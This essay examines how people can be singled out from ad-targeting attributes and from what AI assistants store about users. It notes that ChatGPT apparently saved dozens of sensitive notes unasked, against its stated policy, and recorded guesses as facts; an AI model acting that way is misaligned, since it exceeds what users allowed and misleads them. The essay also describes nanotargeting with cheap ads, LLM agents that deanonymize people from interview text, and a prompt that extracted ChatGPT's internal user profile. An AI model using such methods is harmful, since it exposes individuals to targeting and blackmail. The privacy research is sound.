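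The 75 percent figures are more reliable than the 90 percent ones. The team collected profiles in three ways to check whether the method affected the results. For a 75 percent chance, the estimates from the three samples were similar, between 4 and 6 rare skills, but for a 90 percent chance they were 9, 10 and 18. Almost half of the profiles came from the United States, which probably makes the estimates a little too high for other countries, since a user who lists such a large country as their location has to be distinguished from more people.

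LinkedIn did not report audiences smaller than 300, so the team had to extend the fitted line over about 8 bits, compared with about 4 for Facebook. They also used a different kind of line, log V = −AN + B, on which every new skill shrinks the audience by the same factor. If skills overlap as interests seem to, the estimates of how many skills single someone out would be too low.

The team ran 15 ads aimed at three of the researchers, each using location and between 7 and 19 random skills. Twelve reached only their target, including all nine that used 13 or more skills. The model had predicted about eleven, so the result provides some reassurance about its accuracy. None of the successful ads cost more than $0.69.

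The team adds that its targets were not unusually easy, because the median audience for their skills was between 10 and 21 million people, compared with 1.2 million for the skills in the dataset. But the 1.2 million figure counts each skill once, however many people list it, so most people's own skills would look popular beside it. Random interests on Facebook were more popular than the catalogue's median for the same reason. The comparison supports this general pattern better than it supports the team's claim about its targets.

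LinkedIn already lets people message individuals, at least their own contacts or for a fee, but an ad aimed at one person is less likely to arouse suspicion. Most people have learned to be wary when a stranger chooses to write to them, while an ad looks like something that thousands of others are seeing. In the LinkedIn experiment, the ad was also usually the first one in the target's feed, and a target saw each successful ad 2.67 times on average over three days.

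### Audience floors at Facebook and LinkedIn

An *audience floor* is the smallest group that an advertising platform lets an advertiser target or measure. Facebook and LinkedIn both had floors when these experiments took place, but neither enforced its floor when advertisers targeted ads.

Facebook's minimum audience sizes date back to a 2010 experiment, which González-Cabañas and colleagues describe. Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues targeted a friend using her sex, workplace and college, knowing that nobody else at her workplace had gone to that college. They then ran a separate version of the ad for each possible age. Facebook delivered only one, which revealed her age. *Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2018) cites this as a way for an advertiser to learn new facts about a person as well as reach them. According to Korolova and colleagues, Facebook responded by refusing to run ads for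 audiences smaller than 20.

The smallest audience size Facebook would report was 20 until 2018, when it raised the minimum to 1,000. This makes it harder for an advertiser to know when an audience has shrunk to one person, but it doesn't stop the advertiser from running the ad. Facebook also required lists of contact details, such as the one Jeremy Corbyn's campaign chiefs used, to include at least 20 people and later 100, but advertisers still managed to reach individuals.

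By late 2020, whatever rule Facebook had adopted after the 2010 experiment was no longer in force. Its system flagged only one of the 21 audiences as too narrow, and the researchers could find no official minimum audience size in its public documentation. A few days after the experiment ended, Facebook closed their advertising account without giving a reason. They could not tell whether nanotargeting was the cause, because they had also used the account for other research that relied heavily on the advertising system.

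LinkedIn's written guidelines required an audience of at least 300. The team reported in April 2023 that this rule did not prevent nanotargeting, and the company's bug-reporting programme closed the report as out of scope. Nanotargeting was still possible in July 2023. When the team tried again that November, LinkedIn was enforcing the minimum and the ad would not run.

One of two remedies González-Cabañas and colleagues proposed for Facebook was to allow fewer than nine interests per ad. They thought this would cost the company little, since an advertising firm told them that fewer than 1 percent of campaigns use more than nine. The limit would hinder an attacker who knows a random selection of someone's interests. It would do much less against one who knows the rarest, because they estimated that four of those are usually enough to single someone out.

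Their other proposal, a minimum of 1,000 active users for every campaign, doesn't depend on which interests the attacker knows. But as the LinkedIn team points out, an ad can still reach its target as long as at least 299 other people are in the audience. Those other readers would spoil a blackmail threat, which loses its force once others have read it. They would hardly affect an offer of a quick, private loan written with Nora's debts in mind, because to them it would look like an ordinary loan advertisement.

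### Learning somebody's interests

An attacker on Facebook would first have to learn what interests Facebook had assigned to the target, which is different from knowing what the target likes. Nora's sister knows about the bees, but she doesn't know which of 99,000 labels Facebook has attached to Nora's account. González-Cabañas and colleagues think an attacker could probably infer a few tens of a target's labels, since most users have hundreds, but their experiment didn't test this.

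An ad that requires 22 interests goes only to people who have all 22, so one wrong guess excludes the target. Narayanan and Shmatikov's program, by contrast, tolerated some errors. If each guess independently had a 95 percent chance of being right, all 22 would be right only 32 percent of the time. Four such guesses would all be right 81 percent of the time, which is another advantage of knowing someone's rare interests.

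However, a label doesn't have to be true to help single someone out. If Facebook wrongly lists sailing as one of Nora's interests, an attacker who knows about the error can still use that label to help pick out her account. The same would apply to a mistaken note in an assistant's profile if the assistant's operator used its notes to select who sees an ad.

LinkedIn removed most of this difficulty, because the skills that users published were the same ones that advertisers could select. The team estimated that at least 258 million people, about a quarter of LinkedIn's users, listed enough skills for an advertiser to single them out with high probability. The estimate is rough because the profiles the team studied were not a random sample. It counts people whom a stranger could have targeted after reading one web page, and the Facebook study has no comparable figure.

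### Coarser interests: Google's Topics

Facebook's interests identify people so well partly because there are so many of them. Google tried a much coarser system, called Topics, in its Chrome browser. Topics sorted the websites a person visited into about 350 subjects, such as news or business, and kept the five most frequent each week. When the person visited a participating site, Chrome gave the site one subject picked at random from the top five for each of the previous three weeks. 5 percent of the time, it substituted a subject drawn at random from the whole list.

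The privacy risk was that two websites could each record their visitors' topics for months, then compare the records to work out which visitors were the same person. Jha, Leonardi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack*, simulated this using the browsing habits of 268 real people. With 1,000 visitors to each site, the sites could correctly match 15 to 17 percent of them at best, and they made false matches less than 0.2 percent of the time. The sites had to discard any topic that had come up only once, since Chrome might have substituted it at random. Without that step, they matched fewer than 2 percent.

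Far more people than that were unique. In the more varied of the two populations that the researchers simulated, up to 92 percent of visitors had a set of topics that nobody else on the same site shared. But a correct match requires a visitor to be unique on both sites, and it also requires both sites to have arrived at the same set of topics. The probability is therefore

(chance of being unique on one site)² × (chance that the two sets agree).

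With 92 percent uniqueness and at most 17 percent correct matches, the two sets can have agreed only about one time in five. Anyone trying to link an assistant's profile to one from another source would face the same problem, because two incomplete records of the same person may not look alike.

The attack also needed 20 to 30 weeks of regular visits, so Jha and colleagues judged it impractical. *Interest-disclosing Mechanisms for Advertising are Privacy-Exposing (not Preserving)* (2023) contradicts this judgment. In its simulation of 250,000 users, some were identifiable without a long wait because people with unusual interests stand out early.

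*A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* (Beugin and McDaniel, 2024) used real browsing histories and found a low risk of re-identification that grew with repeated observation. Advertisers could re-identify 2 percent of 1,207 users across websites after observing their topics once, 3 percent after two observations and 4 percent after three.

Topics revealed less than Facebook's interests for two reasons. A random pick from 350 categories provides at most about 8.5 bits of information on average, and much less when the categories are as popular as search engines or news. Chrome also released the topics a few at a time, with some false ones mixed in. Random sampling can protect people even when the underlying list is detailed. In *Measuring Re-identification Risk* (2023), Carey, Dick and colleagues, most of them from Google, examined a large dataset of the songs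 people had listened to. They estimated a re-identification risk of about 1 percent from four independent random samples of each person's listening. In the phone study, by contrast, four known places and times were enough to single out nearly everyone.

Google announced on 17 October 2025 that it would retire Topics and most of the related technologies (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*). Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* gives low adoption as one reason. In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, a notice to Chrome's developers, Xiao (2025) reported that 13 percent of page loads used Topics. By June 2026 the share had fallen to 4.9 percent, and Xiao proposed a gradual removal that would first make requests for topics fail and then replace the system with an empty placeholder. Google's September release notes, *Chrome 153*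 (2026), list the removal of several related technologies but not of Topics, so some of it may still be in the browser.

Topics was supposed to replace the cookies that advertising networks use, but Google has now decided to keep those cookies in Chrome. Grib and colleagues found that 75 percent of the popular websites they examined still use cookies that can track a person across sites.

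## What an assistant infers and stores about a user

Facebook and LinkedIn let advertisers choose from fixed lists of interests and skills. An assistant's notes about Nora are ordinary sentences, so they can record anything she types, including things that aren't on any advertising list. The second premise is that a regular user's profile holds enough attributes to make that person unique, and that the attributes are accurate. A profile may meet only one of these conditions, since a long one may be full of mistakes and an accurate one may be too short to identify someone uniquely.

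### From conversation to profile

A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. For an assistant to use in June what Nora typed in March, other software has to store the information and add it to the model's input. The main assistants do this in three ways, and most combine them.

The oldest way to store information about a user is a list of saved notes. Suppose Nora asks how to treat her hives for mites. During the conversation, ChatGPT can use a tool called "bio" to save a sentence such as "User keeps bees" in a separate store. She can ask for this by typing "remember that I keep bees", but ChatGPT can also do it without being asked. The note is then available in all her later conversations.

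A second way is to summarise past conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which writes a description of the user from many of their chats. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new version, gives the example of a user who is going to Singapore in July. After the trip, the process should change the description to say that the user went there.

In the third way, the assistant searches old conversations when a question seems to require it, and the model draws conclusions for that one reply without relying on a stored description. If Nora asks whether she can afford a holiday, the model might find the loan and the separation and answer cautiously, even though "short of money" appears nowhere in her notes. An inference like this isn't saved as an entry that she could read or delete.

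By October 2026, ChatGPT relied mainly on summaries to remember users. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* calls the list of saved notes "legacy" and describes its replacement as a broader summary that ChatGPT continually updates. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read an overview of what ChatGPT may use, but OpenAI warns that it leaves out some details. They can also click "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT bring up a subject less often but does not delete the chat or email it came from.

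Anthropic's assistant, Claude, used to summarise a user's conversations every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it now saves individual topics during the conversation, in short files that the user can read, edit or delete. The feature is on by default for individual users. The older version focused on work, but Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, also lists the people and places in a user's life among the things Claude stores. Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the notes Claude saved from it.

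Unless the user chooses otherwise, Claude doesn't save notes on sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. It never saves some other information, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status. These rules limit the damage if someone else reads the notes, but they do little to prevent identification. For example, the facts that make Nora unique are about Leeds, chemistry and bees, and none of them is sensitive.

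Google's assistant, Gemini, can use the widest range of sources. Google first let paying adult subscribers in the United States connect it to their Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps and YouTube accounts. Google says that Gemini checks for each prompt whether past chats or anything in the connected apps would help, which is close to the third way. A connected mailbox almost certainly provides plenty of information about a user, since most people's email contains their full name, their address and years of purchases.

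### The notes of 65 regular users

Dash and colleagues provide the best evidence of what ended up in ChatGPT's saved notes. Their 80 participants had each used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations with it. The researchers searched the donated records for every message to the "bio" tool that had changed a user's notes. They found 2,050 notes from 1,058 conversations. These notes belonged to 65 of the participants, who had about 32 each on average, and the other 15 had none.

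ChatGPT had saved nearly all of these without being asked. Only 84 of the 2,050, about 4 percent, followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory". The true share of requested notes may be somewhat higher, because the listed phrases are English and 60 percent of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But even if the search missed half of the requests, more than 90 percent of the notes would still be unrequested.

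The researchers had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, classify the notes by content. It found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28 percent of them. Of the people who had notes, 63 percent had at least one that contained a name, and 62 percent had at least one that contained information about economic circumstances. These figures are approximate, since when two of the researchers classified a sample of 100 notes by hand, they agreed with each other 88 percent of the time and with the model only 74 percent. Still, unlike Nora's notes, most people's seem to include a name, though perhaps only a first name.

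About 7 percent of the 2,050 notes, or roughly 143, fell into the categories that European law protects most strictly, usually health. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not save such information unless the user asked, but the researchers detected only 84 requests to save information of any kind. Unless the classification was badly wrong, ChatGPT saved dozens of sensitive notes without being asked.

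Fifty-two percent of the notes described someone's state of mind, and the model agreed with the human classifiers on these 93 percent of the time. Nearly three-quarters of these notes recorded something the user wanted, 16 percent recorded intentions, 14 percent emotions and 11 percent beliefs. One participant had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. Another relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

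Notes like these do little to distinguish a person, because millions of people feel lonely or want to change their lives. The notes would be much more useful to someone who had already found the person and wanted to influence them. A profile therefore helps less with identification than its length suggests.

Someone who obtains a user's full history gets many more attributes than someone who obtains only the notes. Users sent 22,971 messages in the 1,058 conversations, and ChatGPT saved a note after about one in eleven. Dash and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find messages that gave away personal information and reword them. For example, it turned "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. GPT-4o reworded 12,784 messages that had not led to a note, more than six times the number that had led to one. That count excludes conversations in which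 ChatGPT saved nothing.

### One user's extracted profile

Dash and colleagues studied the saved notes, which OpenAI has since largely replaced. A profile that the programmer Simon Willison extracted in 2025 gives a better idea of the summaries. He used a widely shared prompt that told ChatGPT to print everything under four internal headings. Schneier's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* reproduces long passages of the profile.

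According to the text, Willison lived in Half Moon Bay, California, and was a keen birdwatcher who especially liked pelicans. He made cocktails and had experimented with prickly pear syrup. He worked on databases, mostly in Python, JavaScript, Rust and SQL, and often compared the carbon emissions of AI with those of flying. He tended to check facts by asking for recalculations or other sources.

A final section on Willison's use of the product listed the name on his account, his type of phone, the age of his account (237 weeks) and the average length of his messages. It also rated 25 percent of his recent messages as "good interaction quality" and 7 percent as bad. Willison hadn't typed any of this into a conversation. He added that ChatGPT wasn't the assistant he used most.

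Half Moon Bay has about 12,000 inhabitants. If one in a hundred is a keen birdwatcher and one in a hundred is a database programmer, only about one person is both, and the details about pelicans and prickly pear syrup would narrow the match further. These shares are guesses, but they would have to be far too low for the profile to fit a second person. Anyone who sees the whole text can skip this calculation, because the text includes the account name.

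One profile can't show what is typical, and Willison is an unusually heavy user of AI with well-defined interests. Some readers who later tried the prompt reported that ChatGPT refused it on the grounds that the text was internal, so the summary became harder to inspect in full, at least by this method.

### The crowd among 1.2 billion users

ChatGPT has many more users than Half Moon Bay or Leeds has residents. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, though the number of people may be lower. Someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026).

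Suppose that a profile contains ten unrelated attributes and that each fits one user in ten, such as "has a dog" or "works in health care". The average number of other users who have all ten is

1,200,000,000 × (1/10)^10 = 0.12,

and by the formula for uniqueness, the chance that nobody else does is e^(−0.12), or about 89 percent. If half of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, the chance would rise to 94 percent.

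Real attributes are related, as the Facebook interests seemed to be, and this weakens the result a great deal. Suppose the first attribute still leaves one user in ten, but each of the other nine leaves one in five of those who remain. The crowd is then about 61 other people instead of a fraction of one. A single rare attribute can make up for this if it has little to do with the others:

| Attributes in the profile | Average number of others who match | Chance of being unique |
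| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten unrelated, each fitting one user in ten | 0.12 | 89% |
| Ten related, as described above | 61 | Almost zero |
| The same ten related ones, plus an unrelated one that fits one user in 1,000 | 0.06 | 94% |

Ten common facts are therefore close to the borderline, and whether they are enough to single out a user depends on how much they overlap. A town narrows the search much further, since at most 800,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users can live in Leeds. Once the profile includes Leeds, the relevant group is the one calculated for Nora at the start, however many people use ChatGPT elsewhere.

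Assistants probably store enough about most people who use them regularly with memory switched on for the premise to hold. An average of 32 saved notes is probably enough even if many of them overlap or record moods and wishes, as long as a few mention a town, an occupation or an unusual hobby. Newer summaries draw on whole chat histories, so they can include more. However, the counts don't show how many of the 65 people had a unique set of notes, and some may have had only two or three notes. Nearly a fifth of the regular users had none.

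### Mistakes, guesses and old news

Dash and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT's notes matched what users had typed. By their main measure, an average of 84 percent of the words in a note also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier notes. This measure is generous, because common words can match by chance and an earlier mistake can make a later one look well supported. When the researchers compared each note only with the message that had triggered it, the overlap was 47 percent.

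In their other, more informative test, GPT-4o read each note alongside the user's history and rated how well the history supported it. It judged that 77 percent of the notes repeated or paraphrased something the user had typed. Another 14 percent were reasonable inferences, 5 percent had weak support and 4 percent had none. Two of the researchers also rated 50 examples and agreed with GPT-4o about 94 percent of the time.

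At those rates, a user with 32 notes would have about three that were weakly supported or unsupported. Some of these may be correct, because GPT-4o couldn't see files users had uploaded, such as a CV containing a name. Others are clearly guesses. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. Another asked for a more interesting occupation for someone, apparently a fictional character, and ChatGPT recorded that this person was now a creative director at a sustainable fashion brand. Anyone reading that note without the conversation could easily mistake it for a fact about the user or a friend.

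A note can also match the conversation and still be false. If Nora asks about custody law for a colleague and writes "I" to keep the question simple, the assistant may record that she is in a custody dispute. Comparing notes with chats can't detect this kind of error, so researchers would have to ask users to find out how often it happens.

OpenAI admits that saved notes tended to become incorrect or irrelevant over time, and Thurrott (2026) reports that they could also contradict one another. Willison's profile placed him in Half Moon Bay based on conversations that ended in October 2024, at least six months before he extracted the profile. He still recognised himself in it, but someone who had since moved might not have.

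The newer summaries seem better. On OpenAI's test of factual recall about users, ChatGPT's score rose from 67.9 percent with the 2025 system to 82.8 percent with the 2026 one, according to *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory System with “Dreaming” Architecture to Cut Stale Context* (2026). The test measures whether ChatGPT uses a fact correctly in a reply, so ChatGPT can fail because the fact was missing from memory or because it didn't use a fact it had stored.

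Any such system also has to choose what to keep. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a test with 20 simulated users and argues that existing memory systems apply the same rule to everyone. Travel plans may be idle curiosity for one person and a year-long honeymoon project for another, and a system with limited space may keep the first and lose the second. In the experiments, a perfect filter for passing matters improved what the system retained, but the filters built for the study achieved only small gains. A profile may therefore be misleading even when each sentence in it is correct. Willison, for example, remarked that his "picked up on the pelican thing" but that he has other interests.

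Labels that a company infers from a user's behaviour can be much less reliable than notes of what the user typed. *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) audited Google Assistant, Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri in 1,171 experiments over 20 months. The researchers created new accounts, asked each assistant questions that suited an invented character, such as a married person or a renter, and then checked which labels the company had attached to the account.

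Google assigned labels to accounts before anyone had asked a question. Of 200 accounts that the researchers left unused for a week, 195 had the labels "homeowner", "not a parent" and "works for a large employer". Alexa assigned no labels in advance, and Siri never assigned any. A label that Google gives to almost everyone does not help to single anyone out, but it would mislead an advertiser who relied on it.

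The questions then changed some of Google's labels but not others. After four weeks, Google correctly labelled eight of the ten accounts that posed as renters and seven of the ten that posed as married people, but only one of the ten that posed as people in a relationship. It never correctly labelled an account that posed as a parent, whatever the age of the invented children. New labels took an average of 18 days to appear. For four labels that the researchers had also tested in spring 2023, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent by summer 2024, and the average delay grew from about 5 days to 16.

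These results apply only partly to chat assistants. Google was choosing between a few broad categories from 20 questions per character, whereas Nora tells her assistant that she has a teenage son. But the audit is a reason to doubt anything in a profile that the user did not state. One reader of Schneier's post asked ChatGPT to describe his personality from his profile. He said it was right about his libertarian leanings and his technical job but wrong about his attention span.

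Accuracy therefore varies within a single profile. Lasting facts that a user has typed, such as a town or a job, are probably right in most cases until the user's life changes. The premise has much weaker support for inferences about character and circumstances, which are less certain. Nora's assistant is more likely to be right that she keeps bees than that she doubts her own judgement about money.

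## Finding the person behind a conversation

A thief who obtains Nora's notes without her name has to find her before he can use them against her. On Facebook, 22 random interests were enough to single out nine users in ten. No similar figure exists for notes and conversations, so researchers have instead measured how often someone who has only the text can find its author.

### Why conversations have no N_P

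Facebook assigned all its users interests from one list and told advertisers how many people had any given combination. This allowed González-Cabañas and colleagues to estimate N_P, the number of interests that makes someone unique.

N_P is undefined for Nora's conversations, because without an agreed unit for counting facts or any crowd sizes, there is no curve to fit. She might type that she keeps bees, that she has two hives and that mites killed a colony last winter. This could count as one fact or three, and nobody can look up how many people lost a colony to mites. The operator could search its own records, but its count would be too low because many beekeepers never mention their bees to an assistant.

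Conversations can reveal much more than interests do. Many users' saved notes include a name, and an employer's name can narrow a search more than a dozen hobbies can. Assistants can also draw out details by asking questions. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares a chat with a search engine's log. A search for "knee pain" reveals little, but an assistant may ask how the injury happened, and the user may then explain when, where and during which sport.

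A detail in a conversation may be about a friend, though, or may be out of date. A wrong label could still help an advertiser on Facebook, but the thief has to compare Nora's notes with a school website or a newsletter, which won't contain her assistant's mistakes.

### What mistakes cost

Suppose the thief has ten facts and each is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is

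0.9^10 ≈ 0.35,

so a search for someone who fits all ten will miss the right person about 65 percent of the time. He could accept anyone who fits at least eight, which would include the right person 93 percent of the time. But this also lets in far more strangers. The table assumes that each fact fits one person in ten, that the facts are unrelated and that he is searching among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

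| Facts that must match | Chance that the right person passes | Average number of strangers who pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 10 of 10 | 35% | 0.12 |
| At least 8 of 10 | 93% | 450 |
| At least 13 of 16 | 93% | 0.05 |

Allowing for mistakes takes about six more facts in this example, and it would take more if the facts overlapped.

Ko and colleagues saw the same effect in the Netflix ratings. They took a few of one subscriber's ratings, changed about half of them by a star, shifted the dates by up to three weeks and asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to find that subscriber among 1,000. GPT-5 succeeded 79 percent of the time with two ratings, 95 percent with four and 99 percent with eight.

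### From posts to names

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify people from ordinary writing, rather than from tidy data such as films and dates. To be able to check the answers, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then had a language model with web search try to name each user from a summary of what remained.

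It correctly named 226 of them, or 67 percent (its *recall*), and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right (its *precision*). Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

A program can raise its precision by answering only when it is confident, but it then finds fewer people. Lermen and colleagues measured this in a larger test that started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among 89,000 on Hacker News. These are the results with precision set at 99 percent:

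| Method | People found |
| --- | --- |
| Older method, comparing lists of attributes | 0.1% |
| Searching for similar summaries | 4.4% |
| The same search, with a language model judging the likeliest matches | 45.1% |

The older method adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's program. It compared only 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, which leave out most of what people write about themselves. The gap between 0.1 and 45.1 percent therefore partly reflects how badly the old approach suits free text. Ko and colleagues tested that approach on the Netflix data, for which it was designed, and it found 56 to 60 percent of subscribers from two ratings.

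Identifying people got harder as the number of candidate accounts grew, but only gradually. At 90 percent precision, the best method found 68 percent of people among 1,000 accounts and 55 percent among 89,000. Extrapolating to a million accounts gives about 45 percent, though nobody has tested that.

Another of their experiments provides the closest equivalent to N_P for free text. They took 9,781 people who discussed films on Reddit, a large collection of public forums, and separated what each person wrote in the main film forum from what they wrote in smaller ones. They then tried to match the two halves using only opinions about films. At 90 percent precision, the method matched 3 percent of the people who mentioned one film in both places, 23 percent of those with five to nine films in common and 48 percent of those with ten or more.

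These rates are far below the Netflix results, where eight ratings were almost always enough to identify someone. The Reddit test had about ten times as many candidates, and people chatting about a film rarely give it a score or say when they saw it, so a model had to guess both. Facts from conversation are vaguer than facts in a database, so it takes more of them to find someone.

In most of these tests, everyone the program looked for was among the candidates, which a thief with stolen profiles couldn't count on. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit accounts into an earlier and a later half, and used them to calculate what would happen if only one person in 10,000 had a match. Their method would still find about 9 percent of the people with matches at 90 percent precision, though they add that estimates for such rare matches are unstable.

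The success rates probably overstate how often the method would identify people who are trying to stay anonymous. Someone who links a Hacker News account to a LinkedIn page may never have been careful about what they posted on Hacker News. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the error rate should carry over to careful users better than the share of people found, because a program that abstains when the evidence is weak should not make more wrong guesses about them.

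Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, studied how a program can turn somebody's posts into a profile before anyone searches for that person. Their system read the posts of 250 very active Reddit users and inferred an average of 86 attributes for each. Fewer than 5 percent of the users had disclosed an explicit identifier. The researchers then searched for the ten who seemed easiest to identify, using LinkedIn's ordinary filters. Each search returned fewer than five profiles, and a search by one user's location, occupation, education and sex returned only one. The user's age and language also matched that profile, but the researchers had no independent proof that it belonged to the same person.

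The researchers chose ten users who were easy to find, so the results don't show how many of the 250 they could have found. In a set of invented accounts, Du and colleagues also replaced a tenth of each user's comments with comments by other people, and the accuracy of the inferred attributes fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. A few stray remarks therefore do little to reduce accuracy, but random comments are easier to discount than consistently misleading ones. If Nora spent three months asking about her sister's diabetes as though it were her own, a program could reasonably infer that Nora has diabetes.

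### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they used AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Several teams have since tried to identify the participants, which makes this the most thoroughly tested set of conversations between real people and an AI.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists mentioned published work, and she matched six of those to specific publications. A match sometimes identified one person, for instance when the work was a dissertation, and otherwise narrowed the search to a paper's authors. Ko and colleagues also identified six scientists. Lermen and colleagues tried their program on 33 interviews and judged that it had named nine people correctly and two wrongly.

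Scientists are unusually easy to find, because the interviewer asked them to describe a recent project and many had published a paper about it. Two later studies covered all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) found 53 that led to a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's authors. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used a stricter check and found 43, or 3.4 percent of the interviews.

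Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm any of these matches, and even confident answers can be wrong. The first attempt in *AgentDoxx* produced 124 confident answers, but 60 of them pointed to the published dataset itself and three to businesses. Wen and Li repeated the search for the rest and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This removes guesses that change between runs, but a mistake the model makes every time would still pass.

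To get around the problem, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. They again removed direct identifiers, but this time they knew who each interview was based on. The five best of 15 model set-ups named 47 to 48 percent of the people. Three models named 15 to 28 percent without searching the web, presumably because they had learned about these people in training.

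The difference between 48 percent and 3.4 percent probably comes mainly from who was in each group. The artificial interviews were all based on people who had public web pages about them, and Wen and Li warn against applying their result to the whole population. The real participants came from many occupations, and some may have almost no public information about them. The 3.4 percent figure is the better guide for a random professional, but it comes from a single interview about work, and a year of notes would reveal more.

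False details gave some protection. In 143 of the artificial interviews that at least one model had solved, Wen and Li replaced the identifying facts they could find with plausible false ones. The models' average success rate at identifying the person fell from 75 to 34 percent. The replacements were far more extensive than the occasional error in an assistant's notes. Some models' responses pointed out that the facts contradicted each other and attributed this to bad transcription.

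### Ordinary chats

Most chats with an assistant, unlike interviews, don't ask people about themselves, and the re-identification results for them are weaker. Ko and colleagues began with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own research group, picked out 30 that seemed relevant to privacy, and masked names, email addresses and file paths. A model with web search identified one person from the whole collection. The researchers could confirm that the answer was right because at most 12 people had contributed. Most of the other conversations supported only a broad description of the user.

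Ko and colleagues had more success with old search histories. In 2006, AOL, an internet company, released a large collection of its users' searches with the names removed. From these, they chose 40 long histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and identified ten people. A year of Nora's chats would probably resemble those histories more than a single session, since her town, her subject and her bees would keep coming up.

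In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested an easier task, matching an unnamed conversation to the same user's earlier ones. The results depended on what people used the AI for. Among programmers using AI coding tools, the method correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of users, although there were only about 30 of them. In WildChat, a public collection of general conversations with OpenAI's models, it did so for about 10 percent. Half of the WildChat conversations contained no more than 45 words from the user, which is very little text to match. The method also succeeded less often when the earlier conversations were older.

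These figures allow for one false match among every ten users who don't appear in the earlier records. If a thief had unnamed chats from 1,000 people and older, named chats from 100 of them, he would get about ten correct matches and 90 false ones at the WildChat rates, which would be of little use for blackmail.

### How conversations reach outsiders

The simplest way to find the person behind a conversation is through a leak. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found that 302.ai, an AI platform, had left 17.6 million files exposed online. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they included private chats and business documents. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that more than 144,000 of the chat logs contained personal information, and that nobody had confirmed any malicious access.

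Users also publish conversations without meaning to. Several assistants let users share a chat through a link, and search engines can list the linked page. Staunstrup (2026), in the Swedish news report *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer*, describes thousands of Claude conversations that people could find through Google in July 2026, some containing medical records or the keys to cryptocurrency accounts. Anthropic has since fixed the problem. Similar exposures had already happened to users of OpenAI's, Meta's and xAI's assistants.

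Researchers and companies release conversations on purpose, as Anthropic did with its interviews. When Li reported her results, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that its redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them, so some may have expected more protection than they got.

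Deleting names before a release offers limited protection. Li, Wen and Li used a standard tool to mask names, dates and similar details in their 53 identifiable interviews, but models could still identify between 26 and 40 of them. When a language model carefully rewrote the interviews and also blurred unusual facts about a person's work, between zero and seven remained identifiable.

Other people could also get access to chats through the courts. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) lists legal proceedings as one route, along with workplace software. Pham and colleagues quote a 2025 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that if there were a lawsuit over a user's most sensitive conversations, "we could be required to produce that". He was describing what could happen, so the remark is weaker evidence than the leaks. Anyone who obtained Nora's chats through her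 divorce case would already know they were hers.

Some outside companies don't need a language model to work out who is writing, because they receive the user's email address along with data from the conversation. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined the trackers that websites use to follow their visitors and found 13 AI chat platforms that passed the title or text of conversations to other companies. On eight of them, a single company also received the email address the user had registered with.

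### Who is hard to find

The third premise, that whoever holds a unique profile can reach that person and nobody else, is not generally true for an outsider who has only the text. He also needs a public source that names the person. If Nora's school didn't publish its teachers' names and the beekeepers' newsletter named nobody, her profile would be just as unique, but he couldn't find her.

The artificial interviews suggest that identification usually fails because this source is missing. When a person's name appeared anywhere in the search results, the models identified that person 91 percent of the time. But even with the best set-up, the name appeared for only 53 percent of the interviews.

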